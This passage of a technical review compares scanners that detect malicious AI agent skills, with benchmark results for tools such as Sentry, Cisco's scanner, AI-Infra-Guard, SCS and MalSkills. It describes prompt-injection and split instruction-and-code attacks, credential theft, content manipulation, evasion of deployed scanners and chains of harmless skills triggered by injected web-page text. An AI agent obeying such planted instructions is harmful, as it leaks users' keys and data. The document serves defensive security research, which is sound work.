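| OSSGadget and NeMo Guardrails | Either | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| OSSGadget and NeMo Guardrails | Both | 94.1% | 80.2% |
| Bandit4Mal and Attention Tracker | Either | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Bandit4Mal and Attention Tracker | Both | 36.2% | 6.1% |

Combining two tools that each flag nearly everything does not make them more useful. Requiring both OSSGadget and NeMo Guardrails to flag a skill removes some false alarms, but the pair still flags four out of five benign skills.

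At the other extreme, requiring two conservative tools to agree removes almost all detections. When Guo and colleagues combined MalGuard with Llama Guard 3 or MELON under this rule, the false-positive rate fell to zero in some cases. They report that recall under strict agreement fell to 5.0%, 3.3% and 2.8%, but they do not clearly match each figure to a pair of tools.

The paper's summary says that recall falls below 6% when both scanners must flag a skill, but this is true only of some pairs. Attention Tracker flags every skill, so pairing it with another scanner gives the same results as using that scanner alone. Its pairing with Bandit4Mal has the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate in the table, but Bandit4Mal has the same gap on its own.

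Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to the relationship between code and instructions, which they say "appears in neither tool's view", but their text tools received SKILL.md and the scripts together. The relationship was therefore in the input of any text tool that read all of it, and the tools failed to use it. A simpler explanation for most of the bad results is that the individual verdicts contained too little information for any rule to combine them well. The experiment shows that these particular tools are a poor basis for a combined scanner, but the general case against separate verdicts depends on the argument about identical pairs.

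The researchers also tested the tools in a supporting role. They started with one of two stronger scanners made for skills, Sentry's full scanner or Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, and added one package scanner and one text tool:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Flag if any of the three fires | With Sentry, F1 went from 88.6% to 88.5% for the best pair. Choosing a pair for maximum recall gave 100.0% recall and a 99.6% false-positive rate. |
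| Flag if the main scanner fires and at least one other agrees | With AI-Infra-Guard, F1 rose from 85.6% to 85.9%, while recall fell from 86.6% to 86.2%. |
| Flag only if all three fire | The false-positive rate fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, and recall fell to about 36%. |

Guo and colleagues report only one improvement, a gain of 0.3 points in F1. This is probably an overestimate, because for each rule they chose the supporting pair that scored best on the benchmark itself. A marketplace would have to choose its pair before knowing which of its new skills were malicious.

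## Language-model scanners that read the whole skill

A whole-skill scanner has a language model read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether the skill's actions fit the purpose in its description. Its verdict depends on both M and C, so the limit on combining two separate verdicts doesn't apply.

To check the presentation editor whose script, finish.py, secretly uploads the file, the scanner puts the description, the body of SKILL.md and the script into one prompt and asks the model to list any risks. The model can then see that the skill is described as editing presentations on the user's own computer, but its instructions tell the agent to run finish.py, which sends the presentation to a server. If the skill is described as cloud storage instead, the model should not flag the upload.

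Guo and colleagues describe the task as judging whether a skill's advertised purpose justifies its actions and the access it requests. This judgment can't be reduced to a fixed pattern, so a model can flag safe skills and miss malicious ones. Developers therefore combine the model with other checks.

### What each scanner adds to the model

Cisco's scanner runs without a language model unless the user turns one on. According to Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documentation, the three default analyzers search all files for known patterns, check compiled Python files and follow data through chains of shell commands. Users can add data-flow analysis of Python code and a language model that reads SKILL.md and the scripts.

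Two further options deal with the model's unreliability. The scanner can run the model several times and keep only the findings that appear in most runs. It can also use a "meta-analyzer", a second model pass that filters the combined findings. Cisco suggests the meta-analyzer for reducing false positives.

Sentry's Skill Scanner has a static mode, which uses fixed rules, and a full mode, which adds a model. AI-Infra-Guard relies more on its model for the verdict. Tencent Zhuque Lab (2026) develops AI-Infra-Guard as part of an open-source platform for testing the security of AI systems, and used it to scan all of ClawHub in April. The lab and the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen) have also released *SkillTrustBench*, a set of 5,520 samples for testing skill scanners, including the lab's own.

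NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines a model with families of patterns. *Cisco AI Skill Scanner*, an audit page on the ClawHub marketplace, lists several of these families, including data theft, excessive permissions and "trigger abuse", which covers descriptions so broad that an agent may load the skill for unrelated tasks. According to Unit 42, ClawHub announced a screening partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June.

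According to its documentation, Snyk's *Agent Scan* runs checks on the user's machine and also sends the skill to a service on Snyk's servers. Snyk describes the engine as several customized models combined with fixed rules.

VirusTotal's Code Insight adds a language model's review to antivirus engines and hash lookups. The Hacker News reports that ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight considers benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. In *The sorry state of skill distribution*, the security company Trail of Bits identifies Code Insight's model as Gemini 3 Flash. ClawHub also runs its own scanner, which uses GPT-5.5 by default.

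### Results on MalSkillBench

Guo and colleagues tested three of these scanners with a language model on the full benchmark:

| Scanner | Model | Recall | Benign skills flagged, of 4,000 | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% | 80.5% |
| Cisco with a model | GPT-5.4 mini | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% | 71.4% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 mini | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% | 84.6% |

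The language model accounts for most of these scanners' recall. Sentry's static mode found only 28.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 548 benign ones. Adding the model raised recall by about 70 percentage points but added 389 false alarms. Adding a model to Cisco's scanner raised recall by 57 points but nearly quadrupled its false alarms. Guo and colleagues don't mention using the meta-analyzer, so Cisco's scanner might produce fewer false alarms in practice.

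The false alarms arise because honest skills also install helper programs, run shell commands and request access tokens. In an extreme case, Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's skills for Office files include a script that loads a compiled library into LibreOffice so that the program works in a restricted environment. Out of context, this looks like something malware would do. Cisco's model took the skill's explanation into account and rated the risk as low, while one of the fixed rules rated it as medium. The lower rating seems reasonable for a skill from Anthropic, but the explanation came from the skill's author, and an attacker can write one too.

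### Why mixed attacks are easier to find than written ones

The recall figures for each attack vector are surprising, given how badly separate text and code scanners performed. Whole-skill scanners find nearly all the mixed attacks and do worst on attacks that are entirely in the text:

| Scanner | Code injection | Mixed | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
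| Cisco with a model | 96.5% | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 99.1% | 74.8% |

These rates appear to cover only the generated skills, because they don't match the published totals otherwise. AI-Infra-Guard missed about 5 of the 568 mixed attacks and 328 of the 1,300 prompt injections.

Guo and colleagues explain that code injection and mixed attacks eventually expose executable code or a download chain, while a prompt injection may leave only sentences. Splitting an attack between instructions and code leaves less evidence in each, so a scanner that reads only one is more likely to miss it. A scanner that reads both sees the instruction that prepares a file and the script that uses it, and can use each to interpret the other.

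These tools can still miss divided attacks despite their high scores. Zhao and colleagues also tested several of them on the PowerPoint skill with the mandatory backup step. AI-Infra-Guard and SkillSpector flagged it, but their reports included some incorrect or irrelevant evidence. Others, including Cisco's scanner, either failed to classify the skill as malicious or gave different results with different models. This is only one skill, but it resembles ordinary software more closely than a script that downloads and runs an unfamiliar program does.

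Content manipulation, which puts biased or false material in the agent's answers, was the type of written attack that two of the scanners detected least often. AI-Infra-Guard found 35.8% of these attacks and Cisco's scanner found 32.1%. Legitimate skills also specify an agent's role and what its answers should contain, so detecting an attack requires judging whether a particular requirement serves the user.

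This behavior accounts for about 107 of the 220 prompt injections that Cisco's scanner missed. Without it, Cisco's scanner would catch about 90% of written attacks and AI-Infra-Guard would catch about 80%, so AI-Infra-Guard has a broader problem with instructions.

Sentry's full mode, the strongest detector in Guo and colleagues' results, found 97.6% of the generated prompt injections and more than 91% of each type of malicious behavior. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection and attacks on the agent itself. The word does describe how AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner perform on content manipulation.

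Sentry may lead partly because it used Claude Haiku 4.5, while the other two scanners used GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 mini to judge whether generated attacks had worked. If sharing a model with the judge helped those two scanners, they still trailed Sentry.

The scanners rank differently on the 703 collected skills. Cisco's scanner found 98.2% of them, Sentry about 96% (inferred from its total number of misses), and AI-Infra-Guard 74.0%. Nearly all of AI-Infra-Guard's misses were skills that deliver malware, usually through a fake prerequisite. It found 72.9% of the 609 malware-delivering skills, while Cisco's scanner found all of them.

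Guo and colleagues suggest that skills containing only a short manifest and the name of an impersonated package gave AI-Infra-Guard's model little to analyze. But Cisco's scanner used the same model and found every one of them, so the prompt or the rule that turns findings into a verdict must also matter. The collected skills came from so few templates that failing to detect one template could account for most of AI-Infra-Guard's misses.

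### How much the choice of model matters

Zhao and colleagues ran three of the scanners with five models on their set of 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. Each cell below gives recall and then the false-positive rate, which is calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Model | AI-Infra-Guard | Cisco Skill Scanner | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% / 23.9% | 98.3% / 57.3% | 99.1% / 60.7% |
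| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% / 13.7% | 87.2% / 39.3% | 96.6% / 48.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% / 15.4% | 95.7% / 58.1% | 80.3% / 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.2% / 15.4% | 81.2% / 53.0% | 86.3% / 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.5% / 22.2% | 86.3% / 59.0% | 78.6% / 63.2% |

AI-Infra-Guard's recall ranges from 61.5% to 94.0% across five models, but GPT-OSS-120B accounts for most of that range. With the other four, the highest and lowest results differ by eight skills out of 117, which could partly be chance.

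With AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-OSS-120B found far fewer malicious skills than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and also flagged more benign ones, so caution about raising alarms does not alone explain its misses. In all three scanners, GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, but Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms.

The scanners still differ when they use a better model. With GPT-5.4, AI-Infra-Guard flagged 24% of the benign skills, while Cisco's scanner flagged 57% and SkillSpector flagged 61%. A published score therefore applies only to the scanner and model tested, and a marketplace that changes either one needs to test again.

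Cost makes such changes tempting. AI-Infra-Guard used an average of 56.9 million tokens to scan the 234 skills, or about 243,000 per skill. At that rate, one scan of the 66,157 ClawHub skills that Zhao and colleagues collected would take about 16 billion tokens. Trail of Bits points out that the cost of running models encourages scanner operators to use weaker ones.

### Snyk's claimed and measured recall

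Snyk claims that its critical-level detectors achieve 90–100% recall with no false positives. Guo and colleagues measured 28.7% recall and 82 false positives on MalSkillBench. Much of the difference comes from the different malicious skills used in the two tests.

Snyk's range comes from three detectors' results on its 76 confirmed malicious skills. The prompt injection detector flagged 91% of them, and the detectors for malicious code and suspicious downloads each flagged 100%. Snyk's scanner had selected those skills for review, so the figures don't measure what share of all attacks the scanner finds.

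The collected skills in MalSkillBench provide a more independent test on similar attacks. Snyk's recall on them was 77.2%, or about 543 of 703. It found 1,130 malicious skills across the whole benchmark, so it caught about 587 of the other 3,241, or 18%. Snyk's recall thus drops somewhat when other researchers choose the real attacks, and much further when most of the attacks are generated and belong to types that rarely appear on ClawHub.

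The scanner's configuration may also have lowered the result. Guo and colleagues classify Snyk's tool as "static rules" and say they ran rule-based tools with their bundled rules. But Snyk's engine also includes models that run on its servers. If the test used only the local checks, the 28.7% doesn't measure the full product. Snyk also treats large-scale scanning through its standard service as abuse and blocks accounts that do it, which would make it harder to test nearly 8,000 skills.

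Guo and colleagues don't say whether their scans reached Snyk's servers, so the size of this effect is unknown. Zhao and colleagues left Snyk out of their comparison because its proprietary service and internal signature database prevented a reproducible test. To settle the question, someone would need to run the hosted version on MalSkillBench with Snyk's permission and publish the version, settings and alerts for each skill.

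The two false-positive results are compatible. Guo and colleagues' 82 false alarms amount to a rate of 2.1%. Snyk found no false alarms among 100 popular skills from skills.sh, but a scanner with a 2.1% false-positive rate would still produce that result about one time in eight. The 100 skills were also an easy test, because Snyk says it tuned its detectors to avoid flagging widely used legitimate skills.

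### How many alarms would be correct on ClawHub

Half of the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, compared with about 1% of those on ClawHub, so the scanners' precision would be much lower there. For a scanner with recall r and false-positive rate f, in a marketplace where a share p of the skills is malicious:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 they collected, so p is 0.95%. If the other 65,530 skills are benign and each scanner has the same recall and false-positive rate as on MalSkillBench, the results would be:

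| Scanner | Malicious skills found, of 627 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 617 | 15,350 | 4% |
| Cisco with a model | 581 | 24,000 | 2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 543 | 10,157 | 5% |
| Snyk | 180 | 1,343 | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 135 | 66 | 67% |

Sentry's scanner would miss only 10 malicious skills, but a reviewer would have to examine about 25 flagged skills for each malicious one. About two-thirds of the skills VirusTotal flagged would be malicious, but it would miss 492 malicious skills. A marketplace could use VirusTotal's verdict to block skills automatically. Using Sentry's verdict that way would block nearly a quarter of the harmless skills, which is too many, so it would be more useful for choosing which skills to check again.

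Among other assumptions, the calculation treats 627 as the total number of malicious skills. That figure is a minimum, because Zhao and colleagues manually reviewed only the candidates that their own scanner had flagged. If the true number were twice as high, Sentry's precision would rise to about 7.5%, and reviewers would still have to check more than 12 flagged skills for each malicious one.

The number of malicious skills can also fall quickly. By 15 July, all 552 malicious skills from the two largest publishers had disappeared from ClawHub's public registry. If the other 75 were the only malicious skills in the collection, about one in 200 of Sentry's alarms would be correct.

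The false-positive rates come from the 4,000 most downloaded skills, and the rest of ClawHub may be different. Popular skills may have more scripts and request more access, which would cause more false alarms, but they may also have clearer instructions, which would cause fewer. The rates could therefore be too high or too low for ClawHub as a whole, but Sentry's would have to fall from 23.4% to below 1% before half of its alarms were correct.

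VirusTotal's 67% is much less certain because it depends on only four false alarms. Random variation alone makes any precision from about 45% to 88% plausible. The benign skills had also passed screening that includes VirusTotal, which favors VirusTotal. On the other hand, its recall on the collected skills was 87.9%, and using that figure instead of its overall recall would raise its precision to 89%. The same substitution would hardly change Sentry's precision, because almost all of Sentry's alarms come from benign skills.

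### Attacks on deployed scanners

In June 2026, Trail of Bits reported that it had defeated ClawHub's screening, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners that skills.sh uses, including Snyk's. Nobody wrote MalSkillBench's attacks to defeat a particular scanner, so a scanner's 98.4% recall on that benchmark doesn't predict its recall against an attacker who prepares for that scanner.

Trail of Bits submitted changes to Cisco's scanner that add a strict mode for checking skills against the format specification and extend its pattern matching and static analysis to JavaScript and TypeScript. It considers the improvement limited because the changes would not stop one of its test attacks and many other programming languages still lack full support. Its post includes no replies from the vendors.

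Cisco warns in its documentation that a scan with no findings doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe, and that human review remains essential. OpenClaw's maintainers likewise called VirusTotal scanning "not a silver bullet" when they introduced it, according to The Hacker News.

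## Tracing data across instructions and code

A whole-skill scanner relies on a language model for most of its verdict, so its results change with the model. The Supply-Chain Scanner for Agent Skills (SCS), which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the model for a narrower task, translating a skill's instructions into a simple program. Fixed rules then trace what that program does with the user's data.

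Security researchers have long traced data through ordinary software. To find a leak in a phone app, an analyzer can mark data from a sensitive source and follow it through the code to see whether it reaches a network call. A SKILL.md file has no variables or function calls to follow, so SCS has to create them.

### From sentences to operations

Zhao and colleagues define 28 operations for the translation, such as read_file, run_script, install_package and http_post, which sends data to a server. They chose operations that recur in attacks on software packages and skills. Each operation covers a single action, so an instruction to read a key and upload it becomes two operations. A sentence about formatting the answer isn't translated into any operation.

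SCS builds its program in five steps:

1. It splits SKILL.md at headings, list items and code blocks, and groups the pieces into batches.
2. A language model translates each batch into statements of the form v = f(a₁, …, aₖ). Here f is one of the 28 operations, each argument is either text from the skill or an earlier variable, and v holds the result. A running table of variables helps the model recognize that "the report" in one batch is a file from an earlier batch.
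3. Fixed checks reject any statement that has broken syntax, an operation outside the list, the wrong arguments or an undefined variable. SCS sends rejected statements back to the model with the errors.
4. SCS repairs lost connections. For example, one statement may read config.json into v1, and the next may parse the words "config.json" instead of the contents of v1. SCS then substitutes the variable.
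5. It parses the skill's Python, JavaScript and shell scripts and joins them to the translated instructions in one dependency graph. The graph connects each value to the operations that use it, even when an instruction passes the value to a script.

The checks in step 3 catch malformed statements but not every wrong translation. If the model leaves out an instruction to upload a file, the remaining statements can still pass every check.

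### Labels that travel with the data

SCS gives every variable v a state with three parts:

σ(v) = ⟨T(v), S(v), C(v)⟩

T stands for trust and S for sensitivity. Both are ordered scales on which a higher number means more risk:

| Level | Trust | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TRUSTED: fully trusted source | PUBLIC: not sensitive |
| 1 | PROVISIONED: local data | INTERNAL: project data |
| 2 | DERIVED: computed from other data | SYSTEM: system configuration |
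| 3 | UNTRUSTED: external or uncontrolled data | SENSITIVE: confidential data |
| 4 | | SECRET: highly sensitive data |

C (capability) is a set of labels for the actions that produced the value, such as READ if it came from a file. Operations have capabilities too. For example, http_post has NETWORK, and run_script has EXEC because it executes code.

Each operation gives its result a base state, which SCS joins with the states of the inputs that affect the result. The join takes the higher level on each scale and keeps all the capabilities:

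⟨t₁, s₁, c₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨t₂, s₂, c₂⟩ = ⟨max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂), c₁ ∪ c₂⟩

A secret combined with public text therefore remains secret. SCS updates the states along the graph until none changes. The process always ends because a state can only move upward and there are finitely many levels and capabilities.

Some operations pass on only part of a state. Parsed text inherits all three labels from the original text, but a server's reply gets its trust level from the server's address and inherits nothing from the data the skill sent.

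Once the labels are final, SCS applies its rules. The rule for data theft is:

S(v) ≥ SENSITIVE and NETWORK ∈ C(f) ⟹ possible data theft

Here v is the data that operation f sends out, and C(f) is f's own set of capabilities. Similar rules use trust or the history of a value. For example, one rule flags a value recovered from a hidden encoding when it reaches an operation that executes code.

Attempts to override the agent's safety rules are an exception. Similar words can appear in a warning or a quoted example, so SCS has a language model decide whether the skill is telling the agent to override the rules.

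### Reading a private key and uploading it

Suppose SKILL.md tells the agent to read the user's private SSH key and upload it. The translation is:

```
v0 = read_file("~/.ssh/id_rsa")
http_post(server, v0)
```

The base state for the result of read_file is ⟨PROVISIONED, PUBLIC, {READ}⟩. Uploading data in that state would not trigger the data-theft rule, because PUBLIC is level 0 and the rule requires at least level 3. But SCS also checks the path and raises the sensitivity of anything the skill reads from a known credential location.

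Zhao and colleagues don't give the exact level for an SSH key, but either SENSITIVE or SECRET is enough. If it is SENSITIVE, v0's state becomes ⟨PROVISIONED, SENSITIVE, {READ}⟩. The second statement sends v0 using an operation with the NETWORK capability, so SCS reports possible data theft.

### What makes a presentation sensitive

The malicious PowerPoint skill, pptx_skill, is harder to detect because its backup step uploads whichever presentation the user has edited, rather than a known credential file. The graph connects that presentation to the upload in file_backup.py, but the data-theft rule also requires the presentation to be classified as SENSITIVE or higher.

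That label has to come from somewhere. The base values that could plausibly apply to the file are:

| Source of the value | Base sensitivity | Enough for the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| read_file: contents of a local file | PUBLIC (0) | No |
| run_script: output of a script | PUBLIC (0) | No |
| user_input: something the user supplied | INTERNAL (1) | No |
| tool_arg: an argument passed to a tool | SECRET (4) | Yes |

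Zhao and colleagues report that SCS consistently identified the skill, but they don't say which label or rule was responsible. SCS most likely treated the file name as a tool argument, since tool_arg is the only one of the 28 operations with a high enough base value. Alternatively, its separate labels for Python functions could have raised the level, or a different rule may have matched a local file being sent to an outside server.

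Under any of these explanations, the alert depends on a general assumption about arguments or files, not on whether a particular presentation is confidential.

The legitimate cloud backup skill described earlier has the same operations and would presumably get the same labels, so SCS would flag it too. The trust, sensitivity and capability labels describe the data and what happens to it, but not what the user installed the skill to do. A model that reads the whole skill can at least compare the upload with the skill's description.

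### Results on 234 skills

Zhao and colleagues tested SCS with five language models on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. The malicious ones came from Wang and colleagues' test set and MaliciousAgentSkillsBench. The benign ones came from the same two sources and from the most-installed skills on ClawHub.

SCS averaged 95.2% recall, 80.2% precision and an F1 score of 86.9% across the five models. It wrongly flagged an average of 28 of the 117 benign skills, or 24%. AI-Infra-Guard, which has a language model judge the whole skill, had the next best F1 score, at 82.9%.

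| Model | SCS: F1 | AI-Infra-Guard: F1 | SCS: correct, of 234 | AI-Infra-Guard: correct, of 234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 208 | 207 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.6% | 86.6% | 202 | 202 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.8% | 86.1% | 199 | 201 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 86.3% | 195 | 199 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.2% | 67.0% | 198 | 163 |

(The numbers of correct verdicts follow from the published accuracy rates.)

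Nearly all of SCS's lead comes from GPT-OSS-120B. With Sonnet 4.6, the two scanners differ by a single skill. Across the other four models, AI-Infra-Guard gave slightly more correct verdicts, 809 to 804. SCS found 24 more malicious skills in those runs but also raised 29 more false alarms.

These results suggest that tracing data makes the choice of model matter less. GPT-OSS-120B was poor at judging whole skills but good enough at translating instructions one step at a time. The results don't show that tracing data makes a scanner more accurate when it already has a good model. SCS used an average of 13.7 million tokens for the full set, about a quarter as many as AI-Infra-Guard.

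### How accurate the translation is

Every later stage of SCS depends on the translation, so Zhao and colleagues tested it separately. They took one instruction step from each of 400 randomly chosen ClawHub skills. Two people independently wrote down what a correct translation had to contain, and a third settled their disagreements.

In one step, for example, the agent has to read the time zone field from a file called USER.md and extract the value. A correct translation must read the file and pass its contents to a second operation that extracts the field. It must also keep the file and field names and add no web request or shell command.

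A translation counted as correct only if it met every requirement. The five models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the steps correctly. Their most common mistakes were leaving out a required operation and misjudging whether a step called for any action. They almost never lost a connection between two operations, but many of the sampled steps were single actions, headings or descriptions, which have no such connections.

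At an error rate of about 6% per step, the model will correctly translate all the instructions in an attack that depends on three of them only 83% of the time, if the errors are independent. SCS's recall was higher, probably because many attacks depend on fewer instructions or leave enough evidence in a script. The test also used steps from randomly chosen skills, so it doesn't show how accurately the model translates instructions that an attacker has worded to confuse it.

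### The search of ClawHub

In the audit of 66,157 ClawHub skills described earlier, Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 of the 2,473 skills that SCS flagged, or 25%. Without the two largest publishers' skills, they confirmed 75 of 1,921, or 4%.

Precision was bound to fall below the test's 80%, because malicious skills are much rarer on ClawHub. Surprisingly, the false-positive rate also fell, from 24% in the test to 2.8% on ClawHub, counting the 1,846 unconfirmed skills as false positives and all skills not known to be malicious as benign. At 24%, SCS would have raised more than 15,000 false alarms.

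Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference or say which model they used for the search. One possible reason is that the test included many popular skills, which may set off more false alarms than typical ones. If so, other scanners may also raise fewer false alarms on ClawHub than tests on popular skills suggest.

### Operations and values that SCS doesn't recognize

SCS has labels for 191 Python functions, 91 JavaScript functions and 59 shell commands. If a script uploads a file through a library function that has no label, the graph may contain no operation with the NETWORK capability, in which case the data-theft rule won't match. The developers can add the function only after someone notices that it's missing.

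SCS can also miss sensitive data when the file path doesn't reveal it. For example, the contents of a file called notes.txt keep the PUBLIC label even if they include a password. The same can happen when a script builds the path at runtime. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both problems, which affect any scanner that relies on recognizable paths and doesn't run the skill.

### MalSkills lets a model make the final decision

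Wang and colleagues' tool MalSkills also builds a graph across a skill's files, but it divides the work differently:

1. Fixed rules find sensitive operations in the code, such as reading a credential or sending a web request. MalSkills has 2,665 of these rules, covering ten programming languages. A language model looks for operations that the rules miss, including those in written instructions, and has to return the lines that contain the evidence instead of a verdict.
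2. MalSkills works out which file, address or command each operation uses, and connects operations that handle the same data.
3. It compares the graph with known patterns of attack. A language model then receives a summary of the graph and judges whether the skill is malicious.

In the troubleshooting skill from earlier, this graph connects the cloud credentials named in config.yaml to the upload in post.js. SCS might miss this connection because it builds its graph from SKILL.md and the scripts, and the command that copies the credentials is in neither.

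Wang and colleagues tested MalSkills on 100 malicious and 100 benign skills from ClawHub. It had an F1 score of 93%, ahead of Cisco's scanner with 88%. They also removed one component at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Version of MalSkills | Malicious skills found, of 100 | Benign skills flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92 | 5 |
| No fixed rules for finding operations | 27 | 0 |
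| No model for finding operations | 91 | 5 |
| No fixed attack patterns | 92 | 5 |
| No model for the final judgment | 82 | 49 |

Fixed rules were good at finding operations, and the model was good at judging whether they amounted to an attack. Without the model's judgment, the tool flagged nearly half of the benign skills, largely because it couldn't distinguish risky-looking installation commands from malicious ones. The fixed attack patterns made no difference to accuracy, although Wang and colleagues argue that they make large scans cheaper and more stable.

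This is a reason to doubt SCS's approach of leaving most verdicts to fixed rules. Zhao and colleagues didn't run a similar experiment, arguing that removing an early stage would leave the later ones with nothing to analyze. They could still have given the finished graph to a language model and compared its verdicts with those of the rules.

Wang and colleagues also scanned 150,108 skills from seven marketplaces. MalSkills flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed 400 (65%) as malicious. The share for SCS was 25%, but the two teams searched different collections and reviewed the results separately, so the figures don't show which scanner is more precise.

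### Why the same tool scores 93% and 74%

In Zhao and colleagues' test, MalSkills had an average F1 score of only 74.2%. Its recall was still high (93.7%), but it flagged about 60% of the benign skills, compared with 5% in Wang and colleagues' test.

The language model explains some of the difference. Wang and colleagues got their 93% with GPT-5.3-Codex, which Zhao and colleagues didn't use. Both teams did use Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, and MalSkills behaved very differently in the two tests:

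| Test of MalSkills with Sonnet 4.6 | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 200 skills | 70% | 14% | 76% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 234 skills | 98% | 74% | 72% |

The tool's F1 scores in the two tests are close, but it missed almost a third of the malicious skills in one test and flagged almost everything in the other.

Different skills probably don't explain all of this, because Zhao and colleagues took many of their malicious skills from Wang and colleagues' set. The teams may have used different versions or settings, or counted different warnings as a "malicious" verdict. Cisco's scanner had a false alarm rate of 53% on average in Zhao and colleagues' test, compared with 23% in Wang and colleagues', so the benign skills may also have been harder to classify.

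### Developers who test their own tools

SCS and MalSkills each came first in the test that its own developers ran. This can happen without cheating, because developers know which settings suit their own tool and usually run competing tools with the default ones. They may also have designed their rules around attacks much like those in the test.

Small samples make the rankings less certain. MalSkills found 92 of 100 malicious skills and raised 5 false alarms, which is consistent with a true recall of about 85% to 96% and a false-alarm rate of about 2% to 11%. These ranges are too narrow if many of the skills come from the same few attackers. Wang and colleagues removed exact copies from their set, but near-copies could remain.

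Scanner rankings also depend on which attacks are tested. Scanners rank in almost the opposite order on the skills Guo and colleagues collected as they do on the full benchmark from the same study. Zhao and colleagues tested on previously reported malicious skills, as did Wang and colleagues, so the rankings in both studies might change with less familiar attacks.

*MaliciousSkillBench* has some useful safeguards. It sorts its malicious skills into 4,588 families with similar structures, and in one of its tests, no family appears in both the training and test sets. Its developers also fixed the alarm thresholds for three public scanners in advance, so they couldn't choose the most flattering ones afterward.

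In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) also tested their own scanner, but on skills that other teams had collected and labeled. In a random sample of 500 malicious and 500 benign skills from MalSkillBench, it caught 91.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the benign ones. If those rates held on ClawHub, where about 1% of skills are malicious, about 42% of the scanner's alarms would be correct. The same calculation gave 4% for Sentry's full scanner. But the 1.2% comes from only six false alarms, so the true share of correct alarms could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%.

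Much of this scanner's precision comes from a second check. After one stage collects every possible problem, a language model examines each one and must quote the lines that support it. The scanner discards any quotation that doesn't match the file. On part of another benchmark, SkillTrustBench, this check cut the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6% and lowered recall by only half a percentage point. As with MalSkills, fixed rules contributed little to the final verdicts. Removing them lowered F1 from 0.970 to 0.969.

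### Harmless skills that form a harmful chain

All the scanners so far judge one skill at a time, but agents often use several skills in one task. Gandhi and colleagues describe two skills by different authors, neither malicious. A backup skill copies the user's SSH keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill collects recent files from that folder and uploads them to a public clipboard service, treating them as diagnostic files.

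Without changing either skill, an attacker can exploit this by putting instructions on a web page that the agent will read. If the agent follows the instructions to make a backup and then prepare a debugging report, it publishes the user's credentials.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes the problem in terms of capabilities. A skill is safe if every possible arrangement of its capabilities is safe. Two skills together allow every arrangement that either allows alone, plus new ones that mix their capabilities. A safe combination therefore implies that each skill is safe, but two safe skills can still be unsafe together. Checking each skill separately misses the new arrangements.

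Capabilities can be arranged in many ways. If an arrangement is an ordered sequence without repeats, a skill with two capabilities has four arrangements. Two such skills with no capabilities in common have 64 together, and 56 of those use capabilities from both skills. Most will be harmless or pointless, so a scanner needs a way to find the few that matter.

### Finding the chains

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) left chains of skills out of its analysis on the grounds that detecting them would require running the skills. Gandhi and colleagues try to detect these chains without running anything. Their scanner analyzes the skill a user wants to install together with those already installed, and builds a graph in which each skill is a point.

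The scanner connects two skills if one writes a file or setting that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. It also looks for skills that choose a target for another skill to act on, or that give an approval another skill relies on. Because some connections exist only in the agent's conversation, a language model can propose additional ones and give a reason for each.

Each skill also gets labels for what it can do, such as reading sensitive data or sending data out. Seven rules then flag dangerous combinations in the graph. In the example, the shared folder connects a skill that reads credentials to one that uploads files, which matches the rule for data theft.

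A language model then checks each suspected chain. It has to find evidence that every skill on the path produces something the next one uses, that the agent could pass it along without the user choosing it, and that the final action goes beyond what the user authorized.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the method on 1,325 sets of skills adapted from SCR-Bench, a benchmark of skills that are harmless alone but may cause harm together. Of these sets, 668 were risky and 657 were not:

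| Method | Risky sets found, of 668 | Safe sets flagged, of 657 |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 665 | 9 |
| SkillsGuard, most sensitive setting | 663 | 214 |
| Language model without a graph | 657 | 362 |

Recall was 99.6% and precision was 98.7%. A language model alone found nearly as many risky sets, but it also flagged more than half of the safe ones. The graph and the final check therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms.

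The near-perfect recall may somewhat overstate how reliably the scanner finds risky sets. In five further runs on 267 of those sets, the complete scanner missed an average of 12 per run, compared with three of all 668 in the main test. SCR-Bench was also the only public benchmark with labeled combinations of skills, and its cases may be easier to recognize than chains that arise by accident.

Using only its fixed checks, without the connections proposed by the model, the scanner found 146 of the 267 risky sets and raised no false alarms. It found almost all of the cases in which data passes between skills, but none of the 117 in which one skill's output makes it unclear what the user has authorized. The fixed checks also miss a shared file if a script sets the file's name while running.

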